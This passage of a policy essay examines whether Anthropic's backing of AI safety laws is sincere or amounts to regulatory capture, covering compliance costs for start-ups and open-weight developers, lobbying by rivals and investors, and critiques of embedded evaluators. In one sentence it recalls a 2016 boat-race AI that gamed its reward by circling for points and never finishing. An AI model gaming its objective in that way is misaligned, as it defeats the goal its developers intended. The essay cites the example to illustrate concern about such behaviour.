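A law can raise costs even for start-ups that it exempts. If the government delays a frontier model for testing, every start-up that builds on that model has to wait too. A large customer may ask all its suppliers for the kind of safety documents that the law requires from the biggest ones. A start-up that modifies someone else's frontier model may need a lawyer to tell it whether it has become a developer, since California counts the computing power used in fine-tuning towards its threshold. The estimates above don't include any of these costs.

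A law that requires outside evaluators also puts late entrants at a disadvantage, because there are few qualified evaluators and established developers already have relationships with them. Under the FRONTIER Act, only licensed evaluators could do the most demanding work. Licensing might make evaluators more trustworthy but also scarcer and more expensive. A newcomer ready to release its first competitive model could lose months waiting for one. The bill would require such evaluations only of the very largest developers, so the risk to entrants would grow if Congress later lowered the bill's revenue threshold.

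Kahn thinks such costs are acceptable. He accepts that restaurant chains comply with food safety rules more easily than independent restaurants do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His comparison supports the general point that safety rules and competition can coexist, but it applies less well to frontier AI. Only a few companies can afford to compete there even without regulation, so losing one entrant would reduce competition far more than losing one restaurant.

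### Open-weight developers

A testing rule can treat open and closed models identically on paper and still be much harder for open ones to meet. Suppose two companies discover, a month after release, that their models can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company that runs its model on its own servers can block the relevant questions that day. The company that let people download its model cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards by retraining it. A regulator would therefore have good reason to demand stronger proof of safety from the second company before release. The extra burden on open-weight developers would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would still benefit closed developers such as Anthropic.

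In July 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones from start-ups and universities, according to Quartz (2026). He also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using this method to copy its models' abilities, and Amodei said he was concerned that it lets China get around American export controls on chips. But a crackdown would protect Anthropic's investment whether or not it improved security, because rivals that cannot learn cheaply from Claude have to spend more on their own research.

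The proposals on distillation and chip exports fit the accusation of hurting rivals better than anything in SB 53, which neither restricts open-weight models nor requires tests that are harder for them. But Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales of its services to companies under Chinese control, and that it gave up significant short-term revenue by doing so.

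### Which companies and investors fought the rules

OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047 in 2024, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic was using the law against them, because large companies commonly resist new rules. It is more telling that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill, and that Anthropic spent weeks trying to weaken it enough for the companies that opposed it to accept. A company that wanted to damage its rivals would have had more reason to keep the parts they disliked most.

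By 2025 the large developers had little to fear from SB 53, and in the end none of them formally opposed it. After the bill became law, OpenAI said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder. The company may have been more hostile before then, as another article in The Decoder mentions reports that it had used legal threats against the bill's supporters.

Even if Anthropic supported SB 53 to raise its rivals' costs, the law barely raises them, and its penalties are too small to change who wins in this market. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the largest fine for a single violation, about every eight minutes.

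Investors resisted longer than the developers. Tech Brew (2025) reported that venture capital firms and industry groups were lobbying against the RAISE Act in November 2025, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz became the largest donors to Leading the Future. These firms own shares in many start-ups, so their opposition is some evidence that start-ups stood to lose from the act. However, OpenAI's president also gave the group millions of dollars, and he would have had no obvious reason to fight rules that protected large developers from small ones. The simplest explanation for the alliance is that its members expected stricter laws to follow and wanted to stop them early.

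Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, came close to saying this when, as Nolan reported, he accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. The strategy he describes is real, since New York did copy much of SB 53. But using one state to influence others is an ordinary political tactic, and it is capture only if the resulting laws serve the industry at the public's expense.

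### Whether Anthropic sought protection from stricter rules

While Sacks worries that Anthropic wants too much regulation, the political scientist Dave Karpf worries that it wants regulation the industry can control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and would require other companies to adopt tests and audits that it already uses. Karpf would prefer existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

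Karpf uses Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators as an example. He has seen advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic with salaries around $400,000. If outside evaluators work beside Anthropic's staff in similar roles for a fifth of the pay, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and people who hope to be hired make poor critics. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they oversee, but they have the government's backing. Amodei later proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which answers part of this objection but doesn't address the difference in pay.

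Anthropic has repeatedly asked for less outside control over the details of a law, including in its 2024 letter on SB 1047 and its leaked federal draft. A company seeking protection from stricter rules would make the same requests. Amodei has also supported a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds to supervise itself. FINRA answers to a government agency with its own powers, and an AI version would need similar supervision to meet Karpf's objection.

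Other decisions are hard to explain if Anthropic's main aim was to avoid strict oversight, since it could have stayed silent on each issue. It opposed the 2025 moratorium, which would have shielded every large developer from state laws. It also supported the audits in Illinois's SB 315 and asked Congress to create a power to block dangerous models.

The evidence for this accusation is therefore stronger than the evidence that Anthropic tried to shut out start-ups, but it applies only to particular requests. The leaked draft is the clearest case, because its preemption clause would have removed existing protections that Anthropic had supported.

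### How sincere belief and self-interest can coincide

Sacks accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering", which suggests that it exaggerates the dangers on purpose. Its founders' history makes this unlikely. Clark recalls that in December 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they published an article about an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race. The system learned to score more points by driving in circles and setting itself on fire, so it never finished. They were already worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal years before Anthropic existed and had products to sell.

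Gavin Baker, the investor whose podcast remarks led to the August 2026 dispute, complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and made business harder for the whole industry. If Baker is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic too, which weakens the argument that they are a sales technique. Amodei blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies and governments (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

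Developers who sincerely want safety laws can still benefit from them. People who fear AI join a company that takes the danger seriously. The company hires testers and writes a safety policy, and its managers see these practices work and come to think them reasonable. When a legislator asks for advice, they recommend the same practices. The resulting law costs the company little and its less careful competitors more, although nobody planned this. The R Street Institute similarly notes, in discussing Yandle's theory, that alliances between campaigners and companies "need not be cynical".

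The same managers may also favor their own interests without realizing it. There are good arguments for and against letting an official block a model without going to court, but an executive whose product the official might block will probably find the arguments for requiring a court more persuasive. This bias will matter most on technical details that few outsiders read.

Safety and profit motives are easiest to tell apart when they would lead a developer to support different laws. Anthropic's support for a duty it does not yet meet would be informative, especially if that duty would delay its next model while slower rivals catch up. Amodei says he wants limits of this kind on the most advanced work. His claim will be easier to test when a legislature considers a specific limit and Anthropic has to say what number it would accept.

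Changes in Anthropic's positions over time could also help distinguish self-interest from belief. The company was a small challenger in 2024 and one of the leaders by 2026. If self-interest explains its positions, it should increasingly favour rules that protect established companies, such as restrictions on distillation or lower thresholds that bring newcomers under regulation. If its beliefs matter more, it should keep supporting exemptions for small firms even when one of them becomes a serious competitor.

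The government accidentally ran a crude version of this test in 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's own models. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* accused Amodei of hypocrisy for protesting after Anthropic had lobbied for controls on Nvidia's chips. But a company can support chip controls and object to a sudden order against its own products without contradicting itself, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

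Private documents would be better evidence than any of this. If Anthropic published the amendments it sends to legislators, as it did with its 2024 letter on SB 1047, outsiders could count how often it asks for more oversight of itself and how often it asks for less. Legislators could also release these documents without the companies' agreement.
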